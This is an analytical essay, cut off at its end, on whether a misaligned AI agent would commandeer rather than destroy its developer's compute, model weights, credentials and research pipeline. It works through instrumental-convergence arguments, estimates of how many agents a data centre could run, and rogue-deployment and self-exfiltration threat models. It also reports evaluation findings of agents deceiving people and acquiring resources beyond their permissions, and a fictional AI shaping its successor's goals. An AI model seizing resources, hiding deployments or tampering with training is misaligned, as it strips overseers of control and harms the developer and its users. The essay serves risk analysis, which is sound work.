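# The Instrumental Case That a Misaligned AI Would Take Over, Not Destroy, Its Developer's Compute

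## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Companies that develop large AI models run them in data centres, both to handle customers' requests and to work on the companies' own projects. Many copies of one model can run at once. A copy that uses software tools to work through a task by itself is called an agent. Inside these companies, agents write code, start experiments and read the results.

The instrumental case is an argument about what AI agents would do with their developer's machines if they had goals the developer did not share. People who accept it expect the agents to take control of the machines rather than wreck them, because working machines and what is stored on them help with almost any goal. Wrecking the machines would lose that help and give the developer a strong reason to shut the agents down.

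Outsiders cannot easily see how much work agents do in this position. METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, got a partial view in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents did significant engineering work at these companies, and when progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did significantly worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating what an adversary would do.

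*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety group Apollo Research, describes three grades of internal use. A model can help an employee with everyday questions, take over part of someone's work, or act as a "virtual coworker" that makes its own decisions on a whole project. The instrumental case is mostly about the virtual coworker, which needs some of the permissions an employee in the same role would have, such as permission to read the company's code or start a job on its chips.

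That puts four kinds of resource within the agent's reach, or close to it:

- Compute is the processors, memory, networks and power on which AI models train and run. An engineer who sets an experiment going on a few hundred chips before she goes home is using compute.
- Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever has them and enough compute can run the model, which is what a hobbyist does after downloading a freely available one to a home computer.
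- Credentials are the keys, tokens and account permissions that let a person or program use a system. The token that lets a script save its changes to a shared code store is one.
- The research pipeline is the code, data, training runs and evaluations with which a developer makes its next models. A nightly job that trains a small trial model, tests it and adds the score to a chart is a piece of it.

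An AI system is misaligned if it pursues something its developer did not intend and would not approve of. Stix and colleagues describe two main ways this could happen. The developer may specify the goal badly, so that training directly rewards the wrong behaviour. Or the model may behave well in training but differently in real use, because the two settings differ too much.

### Final goals and instrumental goals

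A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. For a climber whose final goal is to reach the summit, getting food for the trip is an instrumental goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

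Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the thesis in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. The word "want" doesn't imply feelings here. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his conference presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) calls a system intelligent if it tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it consists of neural networks or theorem provers.

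His example in the talk is a robot that plays chess. If someone turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it rates any action that lets this happen very low and will act to prevent it, although nobody gave it a goal of staying on. The same reasoning applies to resources, because more space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, extends the example to computing power. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, so it acquires a subgoal of getting more, and breaking into other computers is one way to do that.

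Later writers tend to start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formulation in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: preserving itself, keeping its present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology, and acquiring resources.

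Omohundro and Bostrom make different assumptions about the agent. Omohundro expects advanced systems to approach the economist's ideal of an agent that maximises expected utility, meaning one that scores possible outcomes, weights each score by the outcome's probability and picks the action with the highest total. He expects this because inconsistent preferences can waste an agent's resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, using up time and energy without ending up better off by its own standards. Bostrom mainly assumes skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He doubts that an agent has a strong general reason to remove every inconsistency in its beliefs, since one that does not expect to meet anybody who would exploit them may lose very little by leaving them alone. Bostrom's version can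 therefore apply to present-day agents, which are clearly not ideal maximisers, as long as they plan well enough to see what would be useful.

Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge of the kind people feel. He points out that most adults file a tax return because failing to do so causes trouble that gets in the way of other things they care about, and nobody would call that a drive. An AI that took over its developer's chips for instrumental reasons would be acting in a similar way, taking them because they help with its other goals rather than because it felt an urge to have them.

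Researchers have tried to formalise the thesis mathematically, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges how leading arguments about AI risk use the thesis. Bostrom himself warns that an agent that has a convergent reason and recognises it can still be hard to predict, because it may pursue the same end by a route nobody thought of.

### Commandeering, destroying and rogue deployments

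An AI commandeers its developer's resources when it uses them for its own ends, without permission, while keeping them working, for example by running its own project on chips meant for a customer. It destroys them when it makes them unusable to everyone, including itself, for example by wiping every copy of a model's weights. Neither term indicates how much harm is done, since a takeover that leaves every machine running could turn out far worse for people than a wrecked data centre.

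Commandeering can take the form of a rogue deployment, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". A rogue deployment is internal if it runs on the developer's own machines and external if it runs on hardware the developer does not control, a distinction that goes back to Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* (2024). A model could start an external one by self-exfiltration, which means copying its own weights to outside machines.

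Commandeering compute is a broader concept than rogue deployment as METR defines it. If a developer approves an agent for a data-cleaning job and the agent spends a tenth of its chip time on something else, it is commandeering compute. But it isn't necessarily a rogue deployment, because people know the agent is running and have allowed it to.

METR concluded that agents inside the four companies in early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months as capabilities grew. METR disclosed that the companies could redact non-public information and could drop out of the exercise without any announcement, but it stands by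 its conclusions.

### The five steps

With these terms in hand, the instrumental case runs as follows.

1. The AI has goals that reach beyond the task in front of it.
2. The developer's compute, weights, credentials and research pipeline would help it to achieve those goals.
3. Destroying the resources forfeits that help.
4. People notice the destruction and respond by shutting the AI down.
5. So commandeering the resources serves the AI's goals better than destroying them.

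The argument requires step 1. Bostrom derives the instrumental value of survival from a final goal that "extends some way into the future", and the same condition applies to keeping a data centre. An agent whose only goal is to make this afternoon's software test pass might take extra chips to do it, but it has no reason to care what happens to them afterwards.

METR's evidence on this step is mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR counts acquiring or using resources without authorisation as overstepping. As of June 2026, however, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action outside artificial scenarios to gain long-term power. This record supports the idea that agents will take what helps them, but gives little support to the idea that they have goals beyond their current task.

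Stix and colleagues describe how such goals might arise. In their hypothetical case, a developer gives an AI the broad mission of improving AI research. Ethics reviews and legal checks slow the work down, and some people try to change the AI's objective. The AI comes to treat all of this as obstruction. When getting around a rule or securing extra resources makes the work go better, the success in effect rewards that behaviour. Eventually, seeking resources becomes a stable tendency that outlasts any single round of training. The developer doesn't have to intend anything sinister, since the mission it assigned was already open-ended. This is only a possible mechanism, and its plausibility depends on how training shapes goals, which remains an open scientific problem.

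Step 2 applies instrumental convergence to the developer's compute. Bostrom notes that more computing power would let an AI run faster and for longer, and that spare physical resources could go into backups and defences. He argues that even a very modest goal can give an AI a reason to acquire more resources. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check their number and specifications repeatedly after making them.

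However, Bostrom adds the condition that acquiring the extra resources has no relevant downside. For an agent inside a company that monitors its machines, taking them risks discovery, which is a relevant downside. Bostrom also allows that an agent without the technology to turn raw resources into something useful may not find it worthwhile to acquire more. So the support for step 2 is weaker for a limited agent under supervision than for the unopposed superintelligence he mostly has in mind.

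Step 3 is nearly a truism for the resources an agent already depends on. Omohundro's chess robot guards against damage to itself and the loss of its resources by storing its data redundantly in several places. An agent that destroys the developer's processors while running on them destroys its own hardware. Bostrom qualifies this point by noting that software can move to new machines and make exact duplicates of itself, so the survival of one particular copy need not matter much to the agent. It matters more that something with the same goals carries on. An agent with a working copy elsewhere would therefore lose less by wrecking the cluster than an agent without one.

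The argument also requires that the AI have some prospect of using the cluster for its own purposes. Omohundro is writing about resources that the system has, whereas the cluster belongs to the developer. If the AI has no such prospect, it forfeits nothing by destroying the cluster, so there is nothing to subtract in step 3.

Step 4 concerns the developer's response. Shutdown is bad for the AI for the same reason it is bad for the chess robot, but having its goals replaced may be worse. Bostrom considers preserving one's final goals in a sense more fundamental than survival, and a developer that has just lost a data centre to its own model would presumably want to give the next model different goals.

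But the developer may also discover commandeering and respond with shutdown. Step 4 favours commandeering only if destruction is easier to notice or brings a harsher response. Destruction is plausibly easier to notice, since every job on a wrecked cluster stops at once, while a few diverted chips can pass for ordinary load. This difference depends on how closely the developer watches, and it shrinks as the AI takes over more of the compute.

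Steps 3 and 4 are separate reasons for the same conclusion. Destroying the machines would deprive the AI of their use even if nobody noticed, and the risk of being shut down would still be a reason not to destroy them if the AI had no use for them. The argument is weaker if both reasons fail than if only one does.

The conclusion in step 5 is a comparison between two options. Write V for how well an option serves the AI's goals, and step 5 comes to no more than this:

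V(commandeer) > V(destroy)

An AI for which that holds may do neither. It could also wait, doing nothing unusual until its position improves, or it could cooperate and do the work that the developer gives it. The ranking

V(cooperate) > V(wait) > V(commandeer) > V(destroy)

is consistent with all five steps, and an AI with that ranking would never touch the cluster. Someone who would sooner borrow a neighbour's car than set fire to it has not thereby announced a plan to borrow it. To get from step 5 to a prediction of takeover, one needs the further premise that commandeering beats waiting and cooperating as well, and nothing in the five steps supplies it.

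An example in Bostrom's paper shows how the ranking could shift. He imagines an AI whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. In some circumstances, its best way to get more decimals may be to promote human welfare or serve its makers' intended purpose, so it will do that. If circumstances change and it expects to get more decimals by acting against people, it will do that instead, even though its goal hasn't changed.

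## What compute, weights, credentials and research pipelines are worth to the model

How far V(commandeer) exceeds V(destroy) depends on what the developer's compute, weights, credentials and research pipelines could do for the AI. The four differ a lot in this respect. A chip running one job has less capacity for others, weights can be copied to many places, and credentials may stop working within hours.

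### Compute

Compute lets a model work on a problem for longer and run more copies of itself. Present-day agents have a fairly mundane reason to want it. In 80,000 Hours' video *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin discusses METR's findings and points out that models usually have to finish a task before their compute credits run out. More compute makes them more likely to finish and to get the approval that training has taught them to pursue. In one of Wiblin's examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit left, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead.

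An AI with longer-term goals would care more about scale, so it helps to work out how many agents a large cluster could run. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is a convenient example because the company building it has disclosed the number of chips. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how much AI compute exists and who uses it, lists 50,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips per building, or 400,000 across all eight planned buildings. Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were operating in April 2026.

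OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, so the calculation has to borrow another company's. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a large model whose weights anyone can download. The file takes up 893 GB, as the programmer Willison (2026) notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware, the newer type of Blackwell chip (GB300) has 288 GB of memory and the older type (GB200) has 192 GB. On the newer type, the sum is:

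893 / 288 ≈ 3.1, so one set of weights needs 4 chips

400,000 / 4 = 100,000 sets of weights

The 259 GB left over on each group of four chips can hold the text that the agents are working on.

The number of agents is much higher than 100,000, because one set of weights can serve many agents at once. The chips process the agents' requests in batches, and each piece of text passes through only a small part of the model. NVIDIA's technical description, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813-NVFP4* (2026), lists 1.65 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time.

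The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures how many coding agents a system can serve before they become too slow. Its simulated agents replay recorded sessions in which real agents fixed problems in public code. NVIDIA, which has an interest in the result because it sells the chips, reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip, compared with 1.4 for the previous generation, the H200. Both figures are for agents producing about 30 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) a second. In a different test, SemiAnalysis found the GB300 up to 2.83 times as productive as the GB200 with the same model, which suggests very roughly 20 agents per GB200 chip.

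| Arrangement on 400,000 chips | Agents at once |
|---|---|
| One agent per set of weights, on four GB300 chips | 100,000 |
| Many agents per set, at the H200 rate | 560,000 |
| Many agents per set, at the rough GB200 rate | 8 million |
| Many agents per set, at the GB300 rate | 23 million |

Abilene has Blackwell chips, so the last two rows apply to DeepSeek's model there. They are probably too high for OpenAI's own model. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarises an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped worldwide through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier (the most capable) models, or billions based on efficient open models. If DeepSeek V4 Pro counts as an efficient model, a frontier agent seems to need at least ten times as much hardware. Abilene could then run roughly one or two million frontier agents, though the true number could easily be several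 times higher or lower.

One agent also doesn't equal one human worker. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares the tokens that AI systems process in a day with the number a person processes while reading, thinking and writing. It estimates that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers, but only on tasks that AI systems can already do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its compute. That prediction depends on large gains in efficiency. But even today's figures imply that 1% of a site like Abilene could run ten thousand or more frontier agents, so an AI could gain a lot without seizing a whole cluster.

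While the AI's project occupies a chip, customers and researchers have to wait for that chip or use another. But there is some slack, since Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres draw on average 60–80% of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance. An AI that used only idle time would cost its developer little beyond electricity. If it took more, it would start to delay other people's work.

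The developer can take compute back by ending the job or cutting the power, and METR judged that agents in early 2026 could not withstand a determined attempt to do so. The developer often isn't the only party that can do this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Oracle, for example, owns the chips at Abilene, so an AI that had completely fooled OpenAI would still need Oracle to leave those machines on.

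Wrecked AI chips would be expensive and slow to replace. Epoch AI's research listing, *Our latest work*, describes a market in which AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and demand exceeds supply. Replacing the chips at Abilene would cost $8 billion at $20,000 apiece, and both OpenAI and any AI that had hoped to use them would have to wait for the new ones.

### Renting compute outside

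The AI would lose less from a wrecked cluster if it could get similar compute elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that much of the rest goes to smaller developers, companies running freely available models, and systems for things like images, biology and robotics. The AI would have to buy or steal access to this compute.

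OpenAI's own spending gives a rough price. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which puts 2025 at about $17 billion. Over that year its capacity grew from 386,000 to about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100, an older chip. If OpenAI had a million of these on average, then:

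$17 billion / (1 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ $2 per H100-equivalent per hour

This is a bulk price for a very large customer, and an AI renting a few chips under a false name would presumably pay more. Epoch AI counts the finished Abilene site as equivalent to a million H100s, with each Blackwell chip counting as 2.5. Four Blackwell chips, enough to hold DeepSeek V4 Pro, would therefore cost about $20 an hour, or $175,000 a year. An AI that stole $10 million could run 57 of these four-chip groups for a year. Abilene has room for 100,000 groups, and renting the whole site would cost about $2 million an hour.

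Earning the money looks harder still, at least for now. In an experiment that Wiblin describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs. The $5,000 would have rented one group of four chips for about ten days.

Outside compute has the advantage that the developer can't switch it off, and at NVIDIA's rate, 57 groups of chips could serve about 13,000 agents running DeepSeek's model. That might be enough for an AI that only wanted to survive somewhere, but an AI whose goals need compute on the scale of a frontier developer has almost nowhere else to get it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and it's hard to see how a thief could keep up payments of that size. So step 3 of the instrumental case, that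 destruction forfeits the help of the developer's resources, is much stronger for an ambitious AI than for a modest one.

### Weights

Weights do nothing without compute. An AI that has both can run more copies of itself, or keep operating after its developer has stopped running it.

Weights are very easy to copy. At ten gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a data-centre connection, the DeepSeek file would take about twelve minutes to transfer. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer can keep using it.

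The same property makes weights hard to take back, because a developer can delete only the copies it controls. This is why some companies guard weights more closely than ordinary chip time. According to Wiblin, as of May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to model weights, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. He knew of no such protection at Meta or xAI. Under a two-person rule, an agent that inherits one employee's permissions can't get the weights with those permissions alone.

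An AI can benefit from its weights without having the file. The developer already loads them onto thousands of chips to serve customers and staff, so an agent with permission to call the model can put more copies of itself to work on the developer's machines. It needs the file only if it wants to leave or to keep running against the developer's wishes, which is one reason staying on the developer's systems can be easier.

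An AI would lose almost nothing by deleting one of many copies of its weights. If it deleted every copy, it would end itself and whatever chance it had of achieving its goals. The developer would lose the product of an expensive training run but could train another model.

Weights also lose commercial value quickly. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold per year. If an AI escaped with its weights and tried to support itself by selling its work, within a year it would be competing with models that could do the same work for a thirteenth of the price. But the weights don't go out of date as a record of the AI's goals. An AI that cared about the distant future might therefore want to keep its present weights safe and also have some influence over the more capable models that come next.

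### Credentials

Credentials let the AI reach the other three resources. Wiblin notes that agents often inherit the permissions of the employee who starts them, so an agent helping a research scientist can do much of what the scientist can do.

Two programs can usually use the same token at once without interfering with each other, but the resources it gives access to may still be scarce. If an employee's account has a limit on chip time and an agent uses it up, the employee's next job will fail and she will probably ask why. The AI can therefore share a credential with its rightful owner at little risk only while it uses little of what the credential gives access to.

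The developer can cancel a known credential in moments, which makes it the easiest of the four resources to take back. The work lies in finding out which ones the AI has. Until then, what a credential is worth to the AI is roughly

value = value of access per hour × hours until someone cancels it

At the bulk price above, an access token for four Blackwell chips is worth about $480 to the AI if it lasts a day and about $5,000 if it lasts ten days. An AI that wanted lasting access would have to keep its credentials valid, which Wiblin counts among the many things a rogue agent must get right for weeks.

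Destroying the credentials would temporarily lock people out of their own systems, but administrators could issue new ones and would almost certainly withhold them from the AI. Credentials are also useless if the systems they open no longer work, so an AI with access to a cluster has more to lose if the cluster is destroyed than an AI without access.

### The research pipeline

The research pipeline gives an AI a way to influence the goals of its successor, the model that the developer trains to replace it. Bostrom's argument that agents have a reason to preserve their goals has some force here. If the successor is more capable and takes over the AI's work, a successor that shares the AI's goals may be more likely to achieve them than an old copy hidden on a few rented chips.

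*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives a fictional example of this. A company called OpenBrain relies on a model called Agent-4 for most of its AI research. Training has left Agent-4 with goals that differ from those in the company's written specification. It cares about succeeding at its tasks and driving AI progress, and it treats the rest of the specification as constraints. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from the data centre, because as long as the company trusts it, it will get to design the next model, Agent-5, which it plans to make loyal to Agent-4.

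Researchers find evidence of this, and the story then splits into two endings. In one, the company carries on. Agent-4's goals are too tangled to write down easily for another system, so it builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, which includes gathering power and resources on its behalf. In the other, the company slows down, shuts Agent-4 off and goes back to an older model that it has more reason to trust.

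The scenario shows what must be true for the research pipeline to be worth so much to a misaligned AI, though it isn't evidence that a real model would behave this way. The AI must do enough of the research to affect the result, people must fail to notice or fail to act, and the AI must be able to give a successor the goals it intends. Human developers can't yet do the last of these reliably, which is how Agent-4 came to be misaligned. An AI that was no better at it could help build a more capable system with goals opposed to its own. It might then prefer to sabotage the successor, which would be a case of selective destruction.

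AI systems already do a growing part of the research. Stix and colleagues note that by 2024 they were generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, though writing code is only part of research and the figure doesn't show who decided what to build. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. The investor Tunguz, writing about OpenAI's figures, notes that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. So the opportunity Agent-4 has in the story exists only in part, but it would grow if agents needed less help with long tasks.

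An AI that leads research would also have permission to direct a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users and half to research and training. The forecast behind *AI 2027* projects that a leading company will use 35% of its compute for research experiments in 2027 and another 20% to generate training data. If AI agents planned those experiments and produced that data, their job would include choosing how to use over half of the company's compute. A misaligned AI in that position might have little need to steal chip time, because it could redirect approved projects towards its own ends. That would still count as commandeering, since nobody approved those ends.

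Several people and agents can work with the same code and data at once, but their experiments compete for chips. The people and agents can also compete over what the research produces. Even if the developer and the AI both want a more capable successor, they want it to pursue different goals.

If the developer discovers that an AI has tampered with training, it can retrain from an earlier model on clean data. This could take months, but the developer regains control of the pipeline. If the tampering goes undetected, each new model may help pass the change on to the next. Stix and colleagues describe such a cycle, in which an AI that covertly pursues its own goals alters the training of its successors and keeps hidden copies of itself until people can hardly intervene.

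If the AI wrecked the research pipeline, it would delay one successor but give up its influence over every later model. The developer would presumably rebuild the pipeline from backups, with more people checking the work and less trust in the AI.

### Dependence on people

Clusters need constant upkeep, which the calculations so far have left out. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the training job for the company's largest model of that year, which ran on up to 16,384 H100 chips, stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these interruptions. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Faulty chips caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, and faults in the chips' main memory caused another 72. Software bugs, network equipment and other parts caused most of the rest.

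Only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention. Software dealt with the others, mostly by restarting the job. A large cluster still needs people, though, because software can move a job away from a broken machine but someone has to replace the failed part.

Meta's numbers give some idea of how fast a neglected cluster would wear out. Its 16,384 chips had 220 faults in the chips and their memory over 54 days, which corresponds to about 9% of the chips per year. Each server held eight chips. If every fault permanently disabled a chip and one dead chip shut down its whole server, about half the servers would be down after a year without repairs. That is pessimistic, because some faults go away after a reset. At the same rate, a site with 400,000 chips would have about 100 such faults a day.

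Meta's count is two years old, and newer chips may have higher or lower failure rates. Epoch AI's more recent figure for average power use, 60–80% of capacity, reflects both maintenance and idle time without separating them, so it can't show whether failure rates have improved.

Power is a more immediate problem than broken chips. Epoch AI says Abilene runs on gas burned on site and grid electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the site's computing hardware at about 824 megawatts in November 2026, slightly more than San Diego's average consumption. Somebody has to keep the gas coming and the turbines and cooling pumps working. If that work stopped, the cluster could shut down long before many of its chips wore out.

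OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their machines, and they need customers and investors to cover the cost. An AI that diverted a large part of the compute from paying customers would reduce the revenue that helps pay for the machines. It would also give the cloud company a reason to end the rental, even if nobody suspected an AI.

An AI could try to manage the upkeep itself by ordering parts and instructing technicians, who might not know who was behind the instructions. Current agents seem poorly suited to this. Wiblin mentions an experiment in which Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. A data centre that draws as much power as a city is presumably harder to run.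 But better planning ability would make agents more capable of this work well before robots could replace the technicians.

Until an AI can replace these people, seized compute keeps its value only while they keep doing their jobs. The AI therefore has a reason to leave normal operations intact, including the repair shifts, the fuel supply and enough of the customers' work to keep the money coming in. Besides sparing the chips, it has to avoid alarming the people around them, which also limits how much it can openly take.

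How much this holds an AI back depends on how long it needs the machines. A week-long project needs power and cooling but could do without most repairs, while one that takes decades also needs replacement chips and the factories that make them. The AI also loses this reason to spare people once machines can do their work. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs leave people alone while a robot economy grows around them, and kill them after human labour is no longer needed.

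## Why most goals favour keeping the compute working

An attempt to take over a cluster can fail, and so can an attempt to wreck it. To compare the two, it helps to give letters to three outcomes and two probabilities:

- H is the value to the AI if it holds the compute.
- N is the value to the AI if nobody has the compute.
- R is the value to the AI if the developer keeps the compute and has stopped the AI.
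- p is the chance that commandeering succeeds.
- q is the chance that destroying succeeds.

"Value" means how well the outcome serves the AI's own goals, whatever they are. If failure of either attempt ends in R, then

V(commandeer) = pH + (1 − p)R = R + p(H − R)

V(destroy) = qN + (1 − q)R = R + q(N − R)

The R at the start of both sums cancels, so commandeering wins when

p(H − R) > q(N − R)

Each side is the chance of success multiplied by how much better success is than being stopped.

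Bostrom describes an AI that wants to calculate the decimals of pi. If the cluster would let it calculate a trillion more of them, H is a trillion. N and R are both zero, because the AI calculates no more digits if the developer has stopped it or if the cluster is wrecked. The right-hand side is therefore zero even if the AI is certain to succeed in destroying the machines, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of commandeering them is worth a billion digits on average. Whenever N equals R and H exceeds R, any p above zero is enough.

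Some goals make N worse than R. An AI that cares about medical research might expect the developer to use the cluster partly for medicine, giving values like H = 10, R = 4 and N = 0. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.9, commandeering is worth 4.6 and destroying is worth 0.4. N can also exceed R, for example if the developer would use the machines against the AI's goals. Commandeering is then better only if p/q is greater than (N − R)/(H − R).

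Like step 5, the inequality leaves out waiting and cooperating. If carrying on with its assigned work were worth 6 to the medical AI, it would neither seize the cluster nor wreck it. The inequality also takes p and q as given, although they depend heavily on how closely the developer watches the AI.

### How many goals favour keeping it

These examples don't show how common each kind of goal is. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, offer a way to measure this. They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, and a discount rate γ (gamma) between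 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next state. As γ approaches 1, it becomes so patient that only its long-run average reward matters.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses the video game Pac-Man as an example. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a "game over" state and stays there. A player who survives can reach thousands of other states. Most ways of assigning rewards to all these states have nothing to do with the game's usual score, but most still make it optimal for a patient agent to stay alive.

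The choice between wrecking and keeping a cluster has a similar structure. Suppose an AI already controls the machines, so it can't fail at either. Wrecking them would leave it in one state forever, while keeping them would let it choose one of four permanent uses: proving theorems, designing drugs, trading shares or training new models.

If the rewards for the five end states are drawn independently from the same distribution, and ties almost never happen, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. A patient AI goes to the state with the highest reward, so wrecking is best for one fifth of reward functions and keeping is best for four fifths. Turner and colleagues don't discuss this example, but the figures follow from the symmetry of the rewards.

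Any five different rewards can be assigned to the five end states in 120 ways. In 24 of them the wrecked cluster gets the highest reward, and in the other 96 one of the four uses of the working cluster does. Turner and colleagues call such a set of rearrangements an orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as oppose it. The general theorem therefore guarantees only that at least as many members of each orbit favour keeping the cluster as favour wrecking it. The exact share depends on the example.

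The theorem for patient agents also requires a symmetry in the environment. The end states on the larger branch must include a copy of those on the smaller one, so that swapping the two sets turns any reward function that favours the smaller branch into one that favours the larger. This example easily meets the requirement because the wrecked state can swap places with any of the four uses. Real environments are messier, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make the requirement hard to meet.

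The share of goals that favour keeping the cluster also depends on how patient the AI is. At γ = 0, the AI compares only the wrecked state with the state it enters just after deciding to keep the cluster, before it has chosen a use. The two states are equally likely to have the higher reward, so the share falls to one half. If every reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the share in this example is 0.5 + 0.3γ, or 77% at γ = 0.9.

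The example can also include the chance of failure, which the paper doesn't consider. Give R a random reward of its own, let H be the best of the four uses, and let N be the wrecked state. Dividing the inequality by q and rearranging shows that commandeering wins when

(p/q)H + (1 − p/q)R > N

The best of four random rewards between 0 and 1 averages 0.8, and a single one averages 0.5. Because N is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, its chance of falling below the left-hand side equals the average of the left-hand side. For a patient AI, and for any p no larger than q, this gives

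share = 0.8(p/q) + 0.5(1 − p/q) = 0.5 + 0.3(p/q)

| Chance of commandeering compared with destroying | Random goals that favour commandeering |
|---|---|
| Equal | 80% |
| Half as large | 65% |
| A tenth as large | 53% |

So a slim majority of random goals still favour commandeering even when destroying is much easier. The table treats N and R as unrelated, which makes the instrumental case look weaker. For an AI like the one that calculates pi, N and R are the same, and a small p doesn't matter.

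Turner and colleagues warn that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Real agents usually see only part of their environment, and trained agents are rarely optimal.

### Compute as a resource that pays for itself

The agents in Turner's theorem have only states that lead to other states, not resources in the ordinary sense. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, and at each step the agent allocates resources among them. The resources allocated to a region limit what the agent can do there. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's total score is the sum of its scores for each region's final state.

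An agent is indifferent to a region if its score there is the same whatever happens. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that gives back the resources it borrows and produces extra, such as building solar panels that generate more energy than it took to make them. The paper proves that if a region the agent is indifferent to offers a cheap lunch, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The same holds for an agent that cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.

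If an AI is indifferent to the machines in a data centre themselves, and they produce more resources than it takes to power and repair them, it would gain nothing by wrecking them and could gain a lot by running them. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, wrecking them would be a null action, one that produces no new resources, and null actions have no instrumental value.

The paper's toy example, the Bit Universe, complicates this. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, permanently ruining it, to get one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip another bit from 0 to 1. If the agent is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all the bits in that region or all but one.

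So this agent takes over the region and ruins it, because burning bits is the only way to get anything out of them. Processors, by contrast, are most useful to an AI while they run. The prediction that an AI would keep a cluster working depends on this fact as well as on the theorem. An AI that badly needed a result this week might run the chips hot enough to wear them out early, which would be closer to what happens in the Bit Universe.

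The model assumes that the agent can always find the best plan, however hard that is to compute. The agent also stands outside its environment, so the model can represent computing power only crudely, for example as something that lets the agent act more often. The model includes no developer who might recover the resources and use them against the agent, so it has no counterpart to R and can't show when an AI would destroy machines to keep them from someone else.

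Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will trade with people as long as it gains more that way than by force. An AI that its developer can easily stop may well gain more by doing its assigned work in return for continued access to compute than by trying to seize the compute.

### Having compute and going after it

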